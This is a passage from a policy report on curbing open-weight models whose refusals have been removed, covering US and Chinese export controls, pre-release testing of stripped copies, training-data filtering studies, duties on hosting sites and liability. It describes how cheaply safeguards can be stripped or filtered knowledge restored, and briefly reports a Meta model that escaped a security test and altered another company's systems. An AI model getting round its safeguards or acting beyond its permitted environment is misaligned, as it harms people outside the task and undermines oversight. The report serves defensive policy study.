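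A domestic law could order the startup to check its customers or to extend its filters, which already cover child sexual abuse and self-harm. Export law would be a clumsier way to do this. If the startup keeps its altered weights private, they aren't "published", even though the original model is, so they are probably subject to export rules. The government could then require a licence before the company serves foreigners, but American customers could carry on as before. The company could also escape the requirement by publishing its weights, which would make the problem worse.

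The demand would also rest on the disputed legal theory that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The US government first relied on that theory in June 2026.

### The licence requirement on Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable. The rule applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Public reports suggested that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown flaws and write attacks. Anthropic said that the problem was minor and that other models shared it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

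Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the government exempted some organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the second letter listed them in an annex and noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. On 30 June, 18 days after the requirement began, a third letter lifted it altogether, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

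The order did at least stop access, because one company held the only authorised copies of the weights and every user had to go through its computers. A similar order to Z.ai or Meta about a model whose weights they had already published would have shut down only their own online services.

The legal basis was much less secure. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters of this kind about particular customers, for example when a chip maker wants to sell to a suspicious buyer in China. Just Security found the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three weak points:

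- BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the code or know-how. Companies had relied on that advice ever since.
- Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.
- One of the two legal grounds concerned the risk of use by foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

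A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers. In July the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Four members of Congress raised a more practical objection in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary. They asked whether other public models had the same ability, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted. This was a fair question in June, and by September Anthropic had partly answered it by testing GLM-5.3. That open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on two hacking tests within about five months. Mythos Preview is older than the models in the order, so the tests don't show that an open-weight model had caught up with those.

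*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that such orders also push other countries away from American models. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. The paper compares this with satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China all paid for their own systems because the United States could switch off GPS. Open-weight models are one of the cheapest ways for a government to protect itself against a similar shutdown, so strict controls on closed models could increase demand for open ones, which controls can't reach.

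### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas. The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, the kind of access the American order blocked.

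The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. GLM-5.3 and the 2024 finding on refusal would presumably qualify. New open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

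American regulators made a similar distinction when they last tried to control model weights. The January 2025 rule that Woodward and Rogoyski describe covered the most advanced closed models but not open-weight ones. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

The two countries that produce nearly all the leading models have both chosen not to pursue what is already public. The Chinese draft could still greatly affect refusal removal, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. If officials used the licensing process to delay or block new releases, people would have fewer capable models to strip. But the draft seems to have been written to address competition and misuse in general, and its promise of simpler licensing suggests that China wants the releases to continue.

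### Whether partial enforcement would be worth it

Supporters of a control can reply that a law can be useful without stopping everyone, as a ban on selling alcohol to children is even though some still get it. If GitHub and Hugging Face deleted removal tools and stripped models, people would have to look for them on obscure websites, where they might download a broken file or a virus instead. The takedowns of pirated Cobalt Strike suggest that steady pressure can at least reduce the number of copies in circulation.

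The reply is right about beginners. Suppose a new open-weight model is the best of its size for 90 days, and deletions make a stripped copy take a week longer to find. A user who keeps looking loses 7 of the 90 days, about 8 per cent of the model's useful life, while a user who gives up loses all of it. A skilled gang that strips its own copy loses an afternoon. The week is an invented figure. The afternoon is probably an overestimate, since the tool's author needed only 90 minutes for Google's model. The benefit of deletions therefore comes almost entirely from people who give up, and beginners are also the people removal tools help most.

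Those people would still have last year's stripped models. A control can only deny them the improvements in newer models, so it would achieve little at first and more as models advance.

Download counts from the main sites would be a misleading measure of a ban's success. They would fall sharply because the files would be gone, but most of the 13 million downloads were probably harmless, and the people who stopped downloading might mostly be novelists and hobbyists. A government would learn more from seized computers and criminal forums, where it could see whether the people it was worried about had changed what they use.

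A ban could also make misuse harder to see. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people move to channels that nobody monitors. Researchers can now count stripped models, test them and see which are popular, because most are on one public website. They would lose much of this ability if the models moved to private file-sharing groups.

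Gomes's evidence for the move is mixed. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips despite American export controls, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using banned AI tools. These examples show that some people get round restrictions, but not how many gave up, which is what supporters of partial enforcement need to know.

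The history of encryption suggests that controls can discourage people in a field before the government gives up on enforcing them. Woodward and Rogoyski count the encryption controls as a failure, because the knowledge spread through papers and free software until the government largely abandoned the rules by 2000. In the meantime, the judges in Bernstein's case found ample evidence that people working in cryptography had begun to censor themselves, for fear of harming their future licence applications.

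## Which other measures could reduce the same harm?

Governments could put duties on the companies that publish models, host them or sell access to them, rather than restrict removal tools. The most promising duty would require developers of the most capable open-weight models to strip the safety behaviors from a copy and test what it can do before release, while they can still keep the weights private. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training makes removal tools less useful to beginners, but a competent engineer can put the knowledge back cheaply. Duties on hosted services are enforceable and barely hinder research, but they don't reach people who run models at home, and liability works mainly against companies.

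| Measure | Could it reach serious misuse? | What would it cost research? | Could a government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a stripped copy before release | Yes, if a bad result stops the release | Little for the test; more for each model withheld | Yes, against developers in its jurisdiction |
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training | Partly, and better for biology than for hacking | Models know less about neighbouring subjects | Only by testing the finished model |
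| Duties on model-sharing sites | Mostly beginners | Little if researchers keep access | Yes, against the main sites |
| Duties on hosted services | Only people who can't run the model themselves | Very little | Yes, except abroad |
| Liability for knowingly helping a criminal | A few suppliers, after the fact | Very little | Yes against companies, rarely against anonymous users |

### Testing a stripped copy before release

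Adam Hadley, whose organisation built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, proposes that anyone about to publish a leading model's weights should first try to remove its refusals, then publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. Hadley doesn't oppose open-weight models, and suspects the future of AI depends on them, but he objects to developers publishing them without testing or disclosing how they behave once their refusals are removed.

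He knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. It retrained them to bring out their most dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and it published how the retrained versions compared with other models.

The part of Hadley's test that checks whether a model's refusals can be removed has a predictable result. Hossain and colleagues managed to tamper with all 21 models they tried, so a rule against publishing any model with removable refusals would stop almost every release, including models too weak to help anyone do much harm. A regulator needs to know how capable the model is once its refusals are removed.

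*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could use that result. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3. Under their proposal, developers would measure the most a well-resourced person could get out of the weights and compare it with what existing tools and models already offer. They would publish the weights if the risk is acceptable even for versions stripped of safety behaviours, restrict or stage the release if the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and hold the model back if it crosses a red line. The limit would be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still filter answers and close accounts.

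The comparison with existing models could let small increases add up, as Tse and colleagues warn. Suppose a regulator allows any release whose stripped copy scores no more than 0.03 above the best stripped model already available, on a scale like FAR.AI's. After ten releases, the top score could have risen from 0.50 to 0.80 even though every model passed. Adding a fixed ceiling on the score would prevent this.

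A developer can release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tried the model first in controlled settings, other users then got access through Z.ai's computers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write this account, so it has an interest in presenting the release as good practice. The staging probably gave defenders some time to find and fix flaws. But publishing the weights ended all of these restrictions, so by the end of August a startup was selling a version stripped of its safety behaviors.

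Testing would hinder research very little, and published results would help researchers who can't afford to test a large model themselves. But when a bad result stops a release, outsiders lose a model they could have studied. Giving vetted researchers access to the withheld weights would reduce that loss, though it would favour established institutions, as the British scheme for authorised testers probably will.

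### The American review and open-weight models

The United States already has a system for government testing of AI models before release, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House showed AI companies a framework for these voluntary reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on similar leaks, adds that the review covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that an open-weight model might still face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

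All of this comes from unnamed sources. The White House hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check the exemption's wording or the official reason for it.

Open-weight models were probably exempted from the review for two reasons. First, Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models did not yet match the best American closed ones, which were the review's main target. Second, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. They were campaigning against restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for what they saw as improper distillation (training one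 model on another's outputs). MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far by also winning an exemption from safety reviews.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the reviews to cover open-weight models and the government to ban any model that fails. He points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the model from testing.

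Opponents reply that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless, because anyone can strip the safeguards that the reviewers approved. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, and that this is no excuse for leaving safeguards out. That is a fair argument for safeguards, but it doesn't answer the objection to the review. If officials test only the version with its refusals in place, they learn little about the version that criminals will run a day later. The two proposals work much better together than alone, because Hadley's test would solve this problem and MacCarthy's ban would give a bad result on that test some consequence.

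A ban would be easiest to enforce against an American developer that hasn't yet published its model. MacCarthy argues that it could also work against models already in circulation, because people usually get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. He accepts that foreign developers, hosts and customers are a real gap. He proposes an agreement with China, and thinks the United States would have more to bargain with if every model had to pass American tests before being sold in the country.

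The gap is large, since Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. An American ban on a Chinese model would stop American businesses from using it, but criminals could still download it from foreign sites. Until China agrees to a similar review, the American one would be useful mainly for stopping dangerous releases by American companies such as Meta and OpenAI.

### The industry dispute

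Nvidia's campaign produced an open letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with signatories including Microsoft, Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

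The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue against a ban on several grounds:

- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run and adapt.
- Many outside researchers can examine an open-weight model and find its weaknesses.
- Closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways that outsiders can't detect.
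- If everyone depends on a few closed models, a failure in one of them affects a great many people.

Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, also argues that the best open-weight models are Chinese, and that if the US government restricts such models, developers elsewhere will still build the next generation of software on Chinese ones.

Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a ban, and it called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. It also thought that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes with them. It wants to require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and to exempt weaker models. Like MacCarthy, it thinks the testing would have to include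 China, and that China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

The signatories and Anthropic disagree mainly about who benefits from wide access. The signatories think defenders do, while Anthropic thinks attackers are at least as likely to. In biology, Anthropic's example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Each side is probably right about its best example. A company can repair its software within days of learning about a flaw, so a defender with a good open-weight model gains a lot. This difference in how fast defenders can respond is a reason to set release limits separately for each danger, with the strictest limit on biology.

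Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of the closed laboratories, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warn of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. A capability threshold reduces this risk, because a startup whose model falls below it would not have to test the model.

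The positions are also closer than they appear in public. The letter's signatories oppose bans and "premature restrictions", but they praise rigorous evaluation and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They don't accept that a developer should have to test, or that a bad result should stop a release. These two requirements matter most for stripped models, because a company can ignore a voluntary test and no one can undo a release.

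Senators were negotiating over both points in September. Stan reports that under their draft, a developer could challenge the government in federal court for blocking its model. The draft covers models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the final threshold covers only the very best models, it could miss an open-weight model that is a few months behind but, once stripped of its safety behaviors, more dangerous in practice than a closed model with its filters running.

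### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to limit a model's dangerous knowledge instead of protecting its refusals, so that a stripped model has little to reveal. Hossain and colleagues point out that many proposed defences work only while someone controls how users retrain the model. Nobody has that control over a model with open weights, so the only defences left are those the developer builds in before release.

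The main method is filtering, in which a developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from a model's training data. Unlike refusal training, filtering works against abliteration, because abliteration makes a model willing to answer but can't supply facts the model never learned. To get those facts from the model, someone has to retrain it on the missing material, or find the material and include it with the question. Tse and colleagues list the second route as a limit of filtering. Anyone who takes it has already found the dangerous documents, so the model saves them less work.

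*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews earlier evidence and finds that filtering training data has worked best when developers removed a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked poorly for instilling habits such as refusing harmful requests, and for removing niche scientific topics. One attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can help much with hacking, because attackers and defenders learn from the same material.

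Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested how far the approach can go.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about a billion weights on text with most of the medical documents removed. At regular intervals during training, they showed each model some of the removed documents and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them. They then retrained each model on medical papers and measured how much text it needed to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered text.

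With filtering alone, the largest model caught up after about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With the extra suppression, it needed about 2.1 million, roughly 20 times as many. The effect grew with model size, and the smallest model needed three times as many tokens. The suppression somewhat damaged knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but hardly affected general knowledge.

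Even with that twentyfold difference, an attacker could undo the protection, by this measure, with only about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens the model originally trained on. But the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions after even more retraining, so catching up on medical papers didn't restore everything it had lost.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a paper from the company AE Studio and researchers including two at Anthropic. They added small separate modules to a model and trained it so that knowledge of each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one specialised kind of code) collected mostly in its own module. Deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject. After a single training run, a developer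 could therefore keep the complete model for vetted users and publish a version without the dangerous modules.

The modules worked about as well as filtering in models of up to five billion weights, and better when the training data was poorly labelled. Roland and colleagues scored each model by how far through normal training a standard model would have to be to match its knowledge of the removed subject. When only half the documents had labels, the filtered model scored 85 per cent, because it learned from dangerous documents that nobody had marked. The modular model scored 60 per cent, so it still knew a good deal about the subject. Roland and colleagues tested only an attacker with about half a million tokens of material, and they expect one with more to recover some of the knowledge. Nobody has yet tried the method on a leading model.

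The evidence against filtering comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. Protein models learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained models of up to three billion weights without any viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and the computing cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

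Maiwald and colleagues also reconsidered the best-known result in favour of filtering, in which a language model with 6.9 billion weights resisted 10,000 steps of retraining. They estimate that someone with the skill and a suitable set of documents could do that much retraining for less than $100 at current prices.

The cost of undoing a filter rises with the size of the model. In the protein study it rose at least roughly in proportion, so the cost for a language model 100 times larger might be $5,000 to $10,000. A state or a well-funded gang would readily pay that, but a teenager with a removal tool wouldn't, and would probably lack the documents and the skill too.

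Filtering therefore protects best against the people who gain most from removal tools. That protection would end if somebody restored the knowledge to a model and posted it, just as people have posted thousands of models with their refusals removed. Fewer people seem likely to do this, because many of those who strip refusals are annoyed by needless ones, and few of them want a model with expert knowledge of virology. Sites could also more easily justify removing a model that someone had deliberately retrained on weapons material.

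A government couldn't easily check what a developer filtered out of trillions of words of training data. But it could retrain a copy of the model before release and record how much work it took to restore the dangerous knowledge. Filtering would make open-weight models less useful to legitimate virologists. Casper and colleagues note that one efficient filter also removed many harmless documents.

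### Model-sharing sites and hosted services

Hadley wants duties to extend after release to the sites that share models and the companies that run them. These companies differ in what they can see. A model-sharing site knows which files it stores but not what people do with them on their own computers. A hosted service can read the requests and answers, while a cloud company that rents out computers often knows only who is paying.

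A site could limit downloads of stripped versions of the most capable models to approved users, instead of deleting them or offering them to everyone. Tse and colleagues suggest controlled downloads of this kind as one way to release a risky model. Someone testing a defence would fill in a form and get the file. A person acting on impulse might not bother, or might not want to leave a name. The site would also have a list of downloaders if police later needed one. Determined users would lie on the form or find a copy elsewhere, so this would do little about organised crime, but it would hinder research much less than deletion.

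The site would need to decide which models to restrict. Checking names and descriptions would catch the many models advertised as abliterated, until uploaders stopped using such labels. Testing each popular upload with a short set of harmful requests would be more reliable, and the site could limit the work to models above a certain capability.

A company that sells hosted access to a stripped model could use the same customer checks and filters that developers of closed models already use. It could also keep logs for a fixed period so that investigators could find out what a suspect had asked.

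Monitoring can invade the privacy of innocent customers. Suppose a service has 50,000 customers, five of whom are planning serious violence, and an automatic filter flags four of those five and 1 per cent of everyone else. Staff would have to review about 504 accounts to find the four. A company could manage that, but staff would be reading the conversations of about 500 innocent people, so the rules should limit who may read the logs and how long the company keeps them.

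The filter would work much worse for a service that sells to security testers, because their ordinary requests look like attacks. Checking the customer is more useful there than reading the requests. The service could ask for proof that the network's owner has agreed to the test, much as Fortra vets buyers of Cobalt Strike.

These duties could become more valuable as models grow. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, while a powerful graphics card for a home computer holds about 32. Almost anyone who wanted to run a stripped version would have to rent computers or buy access from someone who had rented them. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

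Hadley accepts that size is an obstacle, but doesn't think it makes a model safe. A company in a permissive country could run a stripped model of that size and sell access to anyone with an account. Smaller models also keep improving, so a laptop will eventually run something as capable as today's largest models. Duties on hosts and services would delay misuse of each new generation of models and make it easier to trace, but they can't do much about older ones.

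### Liability for harm

Someone who uses a stripped model to plan a bombing has already committed a crime in most countries, so a separate offence of using the model would add little. But existing law may miss people who knowingly help such a person.

A cybercrime forum user who recommended a removal tool to somebody planning scam calls knew what it was for. A law could make it an offence to supply a removal tool, a stripped model or access to one while knowing that a particular person means to use it for serious crime. FAR.AI would not be liable, because it knows of no such person among those who download its toolkit. Most other developers of removal tools would not be liable either. The offence would apply to very few people, and police would have to identify them first, but it would barely hinder legitimate research.

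It would matter more for companies. If police told a hosted service that a customer was using its model to defraud pensioners, and the service kept the account open, a prosecutor could easily prove that it knew about the fraud. That risk should persuade most services to act on warnings.

Holding the original developer liable for harm is harder to design well. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification, in several countries, which makes it difficult to decide who is responsible. For example, a Chinese company might train a model, an anonymous hobbyist might remove its safeguards, an American site might share it and a British fraudster might use it. If the developer were liable for everything that followed, it would have to stop publishing capable models, because no known method reliably prevents others from removing the safeguards.

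A duty of care is more moderate. According to Stan, the Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A court would presumably compare a developer's precautions with what a careful company would have done. If it became normal practice to test copies of a model with their safety behaviors removed, a developer that skipped the test would have trouble defending itself.

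States may act before Congress does. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. If a six-monthly test finds a problem in a closed model, the developer can correct or withdraw it, but developers can't recall open weights, so only a test before release can prevent harm from an open-weight model. The Senate draft, however, would override state AI laws.

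### Modified models under the EU AI Act

The European Union has the most developed rules on who is responsible for a modified model. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market has duties such as documenting it. Somebody who modifies the model can become subject to those duties for the modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest applying this when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

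Refusal removal falls far below that threshold. If a model took $12 million of computing to train, a person could spend almost $4 million altering it before becoming responsible. Arditi and colleagues spent less than $5 removing refusals from a model with 70 billion weights.

The threshold makes sense as a way to spare thousands of small companies that adapt models to their own needs. The amount of computing used in a modification is a reasonable guide to how much new ability it adds, but a very poor guide to how much protection it removes. The Commission could add a second test that imposes some duties on anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and then offers the model to the public, however little computing they used. This would work for hosted services but would be nearly impossible to enforce against anonymous uploaders. It would also cover researchers who post stripped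 models, unless the Commission exempted them.

For the most capable models, the Act relies on the original developer. It spares open-source models some of the paperwork, unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. European regulators could therefore ask for something close to Hadley's test without a new law, by including refusal removal among the attacks that developers of open-weight models must simulate.
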